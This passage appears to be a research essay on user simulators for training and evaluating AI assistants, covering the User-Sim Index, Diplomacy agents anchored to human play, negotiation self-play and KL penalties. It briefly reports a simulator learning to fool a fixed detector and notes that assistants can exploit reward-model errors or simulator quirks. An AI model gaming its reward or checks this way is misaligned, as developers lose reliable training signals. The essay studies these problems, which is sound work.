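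The researchers replaced the simulated user with 451 people living in the United States, who acted out all 165 tasks three times. The agent, based on GPT-5.2, stayed the same. They then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators and compared them with the people using their User-Sim Index, an average of six scores, each out of 100.

Four of the scores describe behaviour: communication style, how the customer gives information, clarification, and reactions when something goes wrong. Each is an average over several simple counts. If a count is M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

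100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

The score is 100 when the two rates are equal. A polite phrase appeared in 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of about 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of about 7.

The fifth score concerns outcomes. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and compared the agent's success rate with simulated and real customers at each level. The average gap, weighted by the number of tasks, is the calibration error, ECE. The sixth score compares ratings. After each conversation, the customer answered a survey about the agent, and the mean absolute error, MAE, is the average distance between the simulator's answers and people's on a scale from 0 to 1. With D1 to D4 for the behaviour scores, the index is

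(D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 · (1 − ECE) + 100 · (1 − MAE)) / 6

These are the results for five of the simulators. The first row compares groups of people with one another:

| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reactions | Outcomes | Ratings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
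| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.2 | 70.9 | 75.4 | 74.8 | 87.5 | 73.3 | 69.5 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
| HumanLike-7B | 35.7 | 55.0 | 51.6 | 65.9 | 78.0 | 72.8 | 59.8 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest of the 31 models. More capable models weren't reliably better at simulating customers. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, well below the much smaller GPT-4o-mini at 72.1.

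The index is a rough measure. Nearly all its counts are averages over everyone, so a simulator could score well by playing the same average customer every time. The "reactions" score counts words of annoyance or changes of plan anywhere in the conversation, whether or not the agent had made a mistake. Weighting the six scores equally is also a choice rather than an empirical result. The separate scores are more informative than the total, and the models clearly differ most from people in style.

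### Easier customers, kinder ratings

The agent succeeded with 63.6% of the human customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to simulated customers giving all the relevant details early, staying cooperative when the agent gets something wrong, and never losing patience. Testing an agent only with such customers overstates its ability.

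The gap between success with simulated users and success with people seems to be wider with newer models. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) report in *MIMESIS* that an agent based on GPT-5.5 succeeded between 82.4% and 84.4% of the time when three frontier models played the customer, and 63.6% of the time with people. Zhou and colleagues obtained exactly the same 63.6% with GPT-5.2, so the figure may come from their study. If it does, part of the gap is due to GPT-5.5 being a better agent than GPT-5.2.

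Simulated customers also rated the agent too generously in the survey. On a scale from "no" to "yes", GPT-5.1 overestimated how human-like people found the agent by 55% of the range, and the overall score by 18%. The benchmark program's results also differed from people's judgements. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as successes. People may be wrong, since someone acting out a script may not notice that the agent has changed the wrong booking. But a developer who uses either the simulated ratings or the program's results as a training reward is teaching the agent something other than what its customers say they want.

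Zhou and colleagues tried to fix the simulator by changing its prompt. They told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration, then tested it on 50 tasks. Some habits became more humanlike, with the share of polite messages falling from 44% to 28%, compared with 11% for people. But the share with long dashes rose from 59% to 73%, compared with 1.7% for people, and signs of emotion became rarer. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was one prompt and one model, so a better prompt may exist, but telling a model how people behave evidently doesn't guarantee that it will behave like them.

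The real gap may be larger than the study suggests. A language-model judge removed human conversations with poor role-play, probably including some with the least cooperative participants. The remaining participants were only pretending to have lost a booking, and a customer with a real flight to catch may be much less patient.

### A good training partner with a low likeness score

The two studies appear to disagree. Suh and colleagues got their best assistant by training it with a simulator fine-tuned on real messages. In Zhou and colleagues' ranking, three of the four models built to imitate users or human conversation came near the bottom. One of the four, UserLM-8B, was trained on WildChat in much the same way as Suh and colleagues' simulator, yet it scored lower than 21 of the 27 general-purpose models.

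Model size doesn't explain this. HumanLike-7B scored almost 10 points lower than Qwen2.5-7B, the model it was fine-tuned from. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, a fine-tuned simulator with 7 billion parameters was nearly as good a training partner as one with 14 billion.

The difference between the tasks explains more. A WildChat user typically wants one thing that fits in a sentence, while a τ-bench customer has to keep track of names, order numbers, preferences and fallback options over a long conversation. Suh and colleagues warn that their simulator would struggle with tasks like τ-bench's because it has learned to follow only a short summary. Zhou and colleagues saw UserLM-8B struggle in this way, sometimes even introducing itself as the customer-service agent. The agent being tested succeeded less often with all four specialised simulators than with people, and the researchers attributed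 this to simulated customers failing to follow their instructions, not to greater realism.

Another difference is that the index measures how closely a simulator resembles people on τ-bench, whereas Suh and colleagues measured how much people liked the assistant trained with it. When they also checked resemblance on WildChat-style conversations, their fine-tuned simulator was closer to people than the role-players on six of nine measures, and the other three were inconclusive. The biggest difference was in ending conversations, which the role-players almost never did. So on ordinary chat, the simulator that resembles people more is also the better one for training, but this doesn't hold when a simulator has to play a kind of user it never learned from.

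*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* supports this explanation by testing prompted and fine-tuned simulators on the same requests. The prompted models mostly covered the task but sounded artificial, while the fine-tuned ones sounded natural but left out requirements. The paper counts a simulated conversation as valid if the user covers at least 80% of what the task requires, ends the conversation, avoids basic errors such as copying out the instructions, and passes for human with at least one of three detectors. Only 14.1% of conversations from the best earlier model, Suh and colleagues' simulator, were valid.

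The human model in an assistance game, Ĥ(h | s, θ), has to reflect the goal θ as well as the situation. A simulator fine-tuned on chat logs writes the way people do but can drift from θ, while a role-playing simulator stays consistent with θ but expresses it as few people would. Drifting from θ probably does less damage in short chats, where there is little to leave out. On a task with seven requirements, an assistant could do everything its simulated user asked and still fail because the user never mentioned three of them.

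A simulator can have both qualities. The same study used reinforcement learning to train a new simulator, UserLM-2.0, rewarding it both for covering the task and for fooling a detector of artificial users. The detector had to be retrained too, because the simulator learned to fool a fixed one within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages in fewer rounds. With a detector retrained every 25 steps, the share of valid conversations reached only 46.2%.

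Phan and colleagues trained a simulator with 9 billion parameters on real conversations, then on records in which users explained why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. Finally, they rewarded it for showing 13 awkward habits found in those records, such as keeping a requirement unspoken, changing the goal halfway and refusing to answer a clarifying question. The simulator scored higher than frontier models on the User-Sim Index. Agents trained with it also did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, across eight environments and with nine simulators that neither group had encountered in training. These agents were tested only with simulated users, though. The role-player's assistant gained 12 points with an unfamiliar simulator and nothing with people, which is a reason to wait for a human study.

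### Larger assistants and newer users

Suh and colleagues' assistants had 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. Training with the fine-tuned simulator raised the share of WildBench requirements met by 9.4 points for the smaller assistant and 10.4 for the larger. For both, the result was 3.8 points higher than with the best role-player. Within that narrow range, the benefit didn't shrink as the assistant grew. A frontier assistant might still gain less, because it may already cope with terse or confusing users. A bad simulator might also do it more harm, since a more capable learner is better at finding and exploiting its partner's quirks.

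The simulator's training data is also dated. WildChat's first million conversations ended in May 2024, when models were much weaker than today's. The second fine-tuned simulator learned from conversations with later models, and its good results are reassuring. But those conversations were still mostly short and in English, and people who give an agent several hours of work may write quite differently.

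### Do current assistants ask?

An assistant trained with users who explain everything has had little reason to ask questions. If this affects how assistants behave in practice, we would expect them to often guess when a request is unclear, and benchmarks suggest they do.

*ClarEval* (2026) gives coding agents deliberately ambiguous instructions. When the agent has only one turn, its most common failure is to ignore the ambiguity and write code for the most likely reading. For example, it might take "clean up" the data to mean deleting every row with a missing value. *Ambig-DS* (2026) finds that data-science agents told to ask sparingly also guess without asking. When told to ask freely, they asked about ambiguous tasks, but they also asked many needless questions about clear ones. The prompt changed how often they asked but didn't make them much better at judging when to ask.

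Agents adapt somewhat to who they are working for. In *LHAW* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked an average of 0.99 questions per task when the missing information was critical and the user was described as a supervisor. It asked an average of 0.22 when the missing information was harmless and the user was described as an executive, who presumably had less time. An assistant that weighs the value of an answer against the burden on the user should shift in this direction.

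*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personalities. The users often left out requirements when they wanted information looked up. GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of those cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model exceeded 5%. The models asked 609 questions in total, of which only 24% were about something the user had left out and 53% were about something the user had already said.

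All four are benchmarks, so they can't measure how often an assistant's wrong guesses cause problems for people using it at work. Companies could estimate this from their own records by counting how often users correct an assumption the assistant could have checked by asking, and how often they abandon the task instead.

*PersonaCUABench* also shows how a poor simulator can make asking look like a mistake. In 78% of their answers, its simulated users added details that weren't in the task, and 9% of answers contradicted the task. In one case, an agent sensibly asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users replied 2025 or 2026, although the website only had data for 2024, and the agent failed every time. The agent passed when it didn't ask. Reinforcement learning in such an environment would teach an assistant to stop asking.

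## Human data as a prior: what it supplies and where it runs out

In a 2019 discussion under his post on the kitchen study, Shah described a game in which two strangers each say "heads" or "tails" without talking first, and both win if they say the same word. He thought a person could probably match another person but would have no hope of matching an arbitrary agent.

Let p be the probability that the partner says "heads" and q the probability that the agent does. They match with probability

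pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Suppose two players each say "heads" or "tails" and win if they match, and 80% of people say "heads". An agent that knows this can always say "heads" and match a person 80% of the time. An agent that knows nothing about its partner can't guarantee more than 50%, because if it favours one word, it may meet a partner who always says the other. To guarantee better, it needs a prior about its partner. Language models get one from human text, which might save developers from building an accurate human model.

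### Learn about people first, or adapt to them later?

Shah was answering a commenter who suggested that an AI system might not need to learn about humans at all, because it could adapt to whatever player it met. The commenter imagined a system with a simplicity prior, meaning that it considers every possible description of its partner and gives shorter ones more weight. Such a system makes only a limited number of mistakes.

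A simple version of the argument shows what the limit depends on. The agent gives each hypothesis about its partner a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and predicts whichever of two actions has more weight behind it. One hypothesis, with weight w, is always right. Whenever the agent makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining weight was on wrong hypotheses, and the agent discards them. After M mistakes, at most 2⁻ᴹ of the weight is left, and this still includes w. Therefore

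M ≤ log₂(1/w)

The agent makes at most three mistakes if human data has already narrowed its partner down to eight equally likely types. Without any data to start from, the limit is about a million mistakes if the right description of a person is a million bits long. For this reason, Shah disagreed that the number of mistakes would be small, and he didn't expect real systems to be powerful enough to use a simplicity prior. The limit also doesn't account for how bad each mistake is, and it doesn't help in a one-round game of heads or tails.

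Shah also pointed out that a system that updates on its partner's behaviour is learning about humans. The commenter conceded that the proposal was really to avoid learning about them during training, but was cautious about it because data on people in many situations forces a model to form a broad picture of them, which developers can later find and use. A system that only adapts need not distinguish a person from their phone or car, and might model humans as able to travel at 150 km/h. The commenter would be suspicious of what such a system learned about human values.

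By the end, the two nearly agreed. Shah thought that AI systems would probably one day just cooperate well with whatever was around them, but that by then they would have a good concept of a human, because humans are a natural category. He expected others to dispute this and didn't defend it.

Language models have learned about people before anyone uses them, as the commenter recommended. But developers can't simply take out the part that models people and inspect it, so they have to test what the whole system has learned.

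### What stands out to a language model

Aharon and colleagues asked language models questions close to Shah's example, such as naming a number that someone else will also name. The models often agreed with one another as much as people did, but they didn't always rely on the same cues as people. The researchers sorted answers by what might make them stand out, such as being in the middle, at an extreme or unlike the rest. On the Nottingham questions, people used most of these cues, while gpt-oss-120B, the model examined, mostly chose central options. If everyone in one group picks the middle option and everyone in another picks the most famous one, members of each group will coordinate perfectly with one another but fail to coordinate with the other group.

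In the game about dividing disks, telling the smaller OpenAI model to choose what would be most salient to people raised the human side's average from 18.8 to 26.4. Like the result with the cultural relevance prompt, this suggests that a model may have information about what stands out to people but not use it unless prompted.

To coordinate on the road, people must adjust to each other within seconds. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which a pedestrian and a car approach the same crossing, and each player controls only their own speed. Players start with 50 points and lose some whenever they speed up or slow down. Whoever crosses first gains 50. If they collide, both lose all their points, and the driver loses a further 100 and the pedestrian a further 150.

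The researchers recorded 3,456 encounters among 96 people. Language models respond too slowly to play live, so they replayed 6,924 moments from the recordings and let a model control one player for two seconds each time. A neural network trained on the human games then estimated the chance of a collision.

Four of the five models, all small and fast ones, raised that chance compared with the original human players. Of these four, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite was also more likely to cross first, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Llama-4-Maverick had no such gain. GPT-5.4-Mini was safer than people but gave way too readily. Only Llama could count as both too cautious and more dangerous, since it slowed down at 39% of the moments, compared with a third for people. DeepSeek kept its speed about two-thirds of the time. Telling the models to predict the other player's movement before acting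 hardly changed the results.

The replay probably makes the models look worse than they are, because the recorded partner was reacting to the original human player and couldn't react to the model. A live partner would have avoided some of these collisions.

Yang and colleagues then compared good and bad human encounters and wrote three principles into the prompt: make the outcome clear early, yield if the other player claims priority and claim it if they yield, and take account of who has the advantage. They trained a small, fast network to copy DeepSeek's decisions under this prompt, and it played live with 24 people. Together, the network and its human partner scored 43% higher than two people did, and nearly four times as high as a person paired with a network that copied DeepSeek without the principles.

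In games between artificial agents, the network with the principles also beat four networks trained to imitate the human recordings. The one trained only on the best encounters did worse than the other three, apparently because its training data included no recoveries from a bad start. Yang and colleagues conclude that imitation can't recover the logic of human coordination. Their experiment supports only the narrower claim that imitating a few thousand short encounters didn't recover it. The principles came from the same recordings. The prompt that contained them also gave DeepSeek running measures of each player's assertiveness and of how uncertain the outcome was, so the principles may not fully explain the result.

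### Do language models expect people to be too rational?

An assistant also has to predict when people will choose badly. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, had five models predict people's choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. They used 9,831 problems that people had answered in an earlier study.

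When the models reasoned step by step, they expected people to choose the gamble with the higher average payout far more consistently than people do. GPT-4o's predictions correlated at 0.94 with that rule, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. Its predictions correlated at only 0.61 with those choices. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had done. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions were noisy, and GPT-4-Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities.

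Liu and colleagues suggest that the training text may be partly responsible, because editing removes mistakes and fallacies from it. They also note that earlier researchers had predicted these choices well using simple machine-learning models and a language model fine-tuned on the choices. In this case, a model learned something from a small set of recorded choices that models hadn't learned from a vast amount of general text.

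The models did much better at guessing what someone likes from what they choose. Over 47 such problems, GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with people's. People also tend to assume that others act rationally, so they make the same mistake as the models. Sharing this assumption may help an assistant when a user chooses words or actions with a human observer in mind, but it will hurt when the user has made an error, as Chan and colleagues' simulations showed.

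GPT-4o is now an old model, but newer comparisons also show differences between models and people. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews 15 studies of strategic games and finds that models are generally fairer, more cooperative, or closer to an equilibrium than people. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), simulated forecasters overreacted to new information in stable conditions, as people do, but less strongly.

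Too much rationality doesn't explain everything, though. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) found that models playing rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma applied familiar human rules of thumb more rigidly than people do and were less sensitive to how the game was changing. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) found that models learning from repeated choices had human-like overall results, but only because they relied heavily on the most recent outcomes.

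Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, show how a model can match people's choices while responding differently to what drives those choices. They asked 12 models to choose between a standard and a premium product, and varied the context, for example by describing the purchase as a treat or as ordinary. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the context suggested pleasure. According to the psychological theory they used, such a context makes people care more about quality and less about price. Only 26% of model-context combinations showed both changes. Larger models weren't reliably more human-like.

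The researchers compared the models with a theory and earlier findings rather than with people answering the same questions, and they studied the models' own choices rather than the models' predictions about users. Still, a user simulator with this fault could match people's average choices at today's prices but wrongly predict what people would do if prices rose.

### Anchoring an agent to human play

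Developers can also use human records to restrain an agent while it trains. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe. Only one can win, but winning is almost impossible without help from others. In the no-press version, players can't exchange messages, so they have to show their intentions through moves such as supporting a neighbour's attack.

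Each simulated player plans its moves to maximise its expected score minus λ times a penalty for departing from a clone of human players, as under the piKL rule used in the building game. Jacob and colleagues had already found that, with a suitable λ, a Diplomacy agent could predict human moves as accurately as the clone while scoring much higher against it.

Bakhtin and colleagues replaced the single λ with a range of values. Their agent, Diplodocus, models some players as following human habits closely and others as playing more to win. It uses a low λ for most of its own moves, so it can predict human habits in others without having to follow them closely itself.

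They entered four agents in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. Seven equally good players would average 14.3%. The ranks cover everyone who played at least five games:

| Agent | How it trained | Average score | Rank out of 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger anchor to human play | 27% | 1 |
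| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker anchor | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Approximate best response to the human clone | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so the anchored agents were clearly better than DORA but not clearly better than BRBot. DORA's design had reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of the game without any human data, which fits the theory that self-play is safe when players have no one to cooperate with.

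Another agent, DNVI, started as a clone of human players and then trained by self-play, with nothing to keep it close to human play. It became worse at predicting human moves as training continued. In games among AI agents, it averaged 15%, compared with 28% and 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus. This suggests that pretraining an assistant on human text may not be enough if later training doesn't keep it close to human conventions.

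These agents were still trying to beat the people they played with, so the tournament shows that an anchor helps an agent get cooperation from people, but not that it helps the agent give those people what they want.

### Self-play that starts from human language

*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) found that self-play improved a language model's cooperation with people. In the game, two players divide a set of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each knows only what the items are worth to them. They discuss the division in ordinary language and then submit separate proposals, and both score zero if the proposals don't match. In the cooperative version, both receive the sum of the two players' points, up to 19. In the semi-competitive version, each keeps their own points, up to 10.

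The researchers had two copies of GPT-3.5 play 500 games, fine-tuned the model on the dialogues that scored above average, and repeated this for up to ten rounds. Sixty people then played with versions from different rounds. The table gives average scores before training and the best averages afterwards:

| Version | With a copy, before | With a copy, after | With people, before | With people, after |
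|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |
| Semi-competitive | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |

Liao and colleagues suggest that a model trained on text by many people may behave more like a varied group of partners than like one agent and its copy. They also suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for private habits to form.

The gains came mostly from learning to complete the game, and the model didn't become a noticeably better negotiator. Before training, two copies reached a valid agreement in only 7% of games. They often failed because they made invalid proposals or invented items. After ten rounds of cooperative training, two copies reached a division where neither player could do better without hurting the other in 90% of games, but the model and a person did so in only 38%. The model's scores with people also started to fall before the tenth round.

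Human data gave nearly the same result much more quickly. In the semi-competitive version, fine-tuning on just 300 recorded games between people gave a score of 4.8 when playing with people, about the same as the best of ten rounds of self-play. Two rounds of self-play after fine-tuning raised the score to 5.7.

### A penalty on the assistant is not a model of the user

Developers often use a similar penalty when they train assistants by reinforcement learning. Let x be the conversation so far, y the assistant's reply and r(x, y) its reward. The reference model, π_ref, is usually a copy of the assistant from before this stage of training. The assistant's policy π then maximises the average of

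r(x, y) − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

The best policy gives each reply a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), which has the same form as the piKL rule. A larger β keeps the assistant closer to the reference model.

In Diplomacy, the clone predicts what a person would do, so the agent can use it to forecast other players. The reference model instead predicts what the assistant would have written. Suppose a user writes "make this report better". The reference model might give a 95% chance of rewriting the report and a 5% chance of asking what is wrong with it, but it doesn't predict whether the user would answer the question, ignore it or leave. An assistant could therefore stay very close to its reference model and still predict its user's responses poorly.

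The penalty does preserve some human conventions, above all ordinary language. Liao and colleagues cite a 2017 negotiation system that started with human dialogue and gradually drifted away from understandable language in self-play. Researchers often use this kind of penalty to prevent such drift. The penalty also limits how far an assistant can exploit errors in its reward model.

But the penalty preserves bad habits along with good ones. If the reward is 1 for rewriting the report and 2 for asking first, with β = 1 the assistant's chance of asking rises from 5% to only 12.5%. With β = 0.25, it rises to 74%. If the reference model learned from conversations in which the assistant rarely asked questions, a strong penalty will help keep its questions rare.

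### Does a human prior scale?

General text adds little expense because developers already train on it. Records of people doing a particular task are more expensive, but a small number can be enough. Laidlaw and colleagues needed only 18 building sessions, and Yang and colleagues collected their road encounters in about 72 hours of participants' time. Hanabi required far more data. Agents trained on about 3,000 games did much worse than those with access to nearly 148,000. In Suh and colleagues' experiments, a larger role-player didn't make up for a lack of records. Records that also show what the person wanted are the hardest to get.

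A prior can also be right about people on average and wrong about most individuals. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that groups of models are more alike and more cooperative than groups of people. According to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), developers can reproduce some of the variation in human choices by changing how they deploy the models, but this doesn't reproduce how people adjust during a game. When people repeatedly decided how much to contribute to a shared fund, their contributions fell over time, while the models' stayed level or rose.

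More data of the same kind won't solve this if the assistant always serves the average user. It has to start from the prior and update on the person it is helping. The limit on mistakes shows why the prior and the updating both matter. The prior leaves fewer types of user to consider, so a few corrections can identify the right one. Users who resemble nobody in the data will have to correct the assistant most often.

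Records of past behavior can't show how people will react to an AI system unlike any they have met. In one experiment cited in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, people played a game in which the best guess is a fixed fraction of the average guess. They chose lower numbers against language models than against other people, presumably because they expected the models to think further ahead. But *Not Yet* (2026), a study of a game in which players divide their forces among several battlefields, suggests that people treated the models' strategies much like human ones, so the effect seems to depend on the game.

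People may also expect the wrong things of an assistant. According to MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people*, people generalise about a model's abilities as they would about a person's, and this misleads them. The participants in the road game didn't know they were playing with an AI system, so the 43% improvement might be larger or smaller with people who knew. A company can collect people's reactions to its assistant once it is in use, but its next model may behave differently.

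Drift gets worse with more training. DNVI stopped resembling human players when it had no anchor to keep it close to human play, and the negotiating model's scores with people declined within ten rounds. An anchor reduces drift, but a strong one also prevents useful changes. The negotiation experiment was far smaller than the training of a commercial assistant, so it is weak evidence of how much drift to expect there.

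For tasks beyond human skill, human data has no examples of success to copy. Anchoring the assistant's own actions to that data therefore becomes a handicap, at least for the substance of its work. A model of the user doesn't have the same limit, because the user is still a person however capable the assistant becomes. Diplodocus already separates the two by predicting that other players will follow human habits while departing from those habits itself. Predicting how people will judge work they can't check is harder, because most records show them judging work they could more or less follow. Their approval of more advanced work may be weak evidence that it is right.

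### Learning from experience instead

The case for doing without human data begins with games such as chess and Go, where programs became far stronger than people by playing against themselves. Imitating human players would have taught them human mistakes. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that self-play can in principle solve any finite two-player zero-sum game, given enough computing power and memory.

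They reply that even unlimited computing power wouldn't guarantee success in cooperative games with people, because people use only a few of the many workable conventions. Language is the clearest example. Agents that learned to communicate by interacting only with one another would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

How much human data matters depends on the task. Some agents did well without it, in the kitchen by keeping out of the way and in Hanabi by relying on the literal content of hints. But a general assistant has to understand requests whose meaning depends on shared habits. The successful self-play in the negotiation game began with a model that had already learned those habits from text.

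An assistant could gain experience from its dealings with users instead of from self-play, and so learn how people react to an AI system and how they change as they get used to it. It would still be using human data, as Shah said of any system that updates on what its partner does. Users would also have to put up with the assistant's early mistakes, and it would make more of them if it started with a poor prior.

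Learning from users also requires a reward. The negotiation game provided an exact score, but Liao and colleagues expect real-world versions to need learned evaluators. More experience will help an assistant predict what users do, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies to inferring what they want. A user who stops replying after the first draft may be satisfied or may have given up, and the conversation log looks the same either way.
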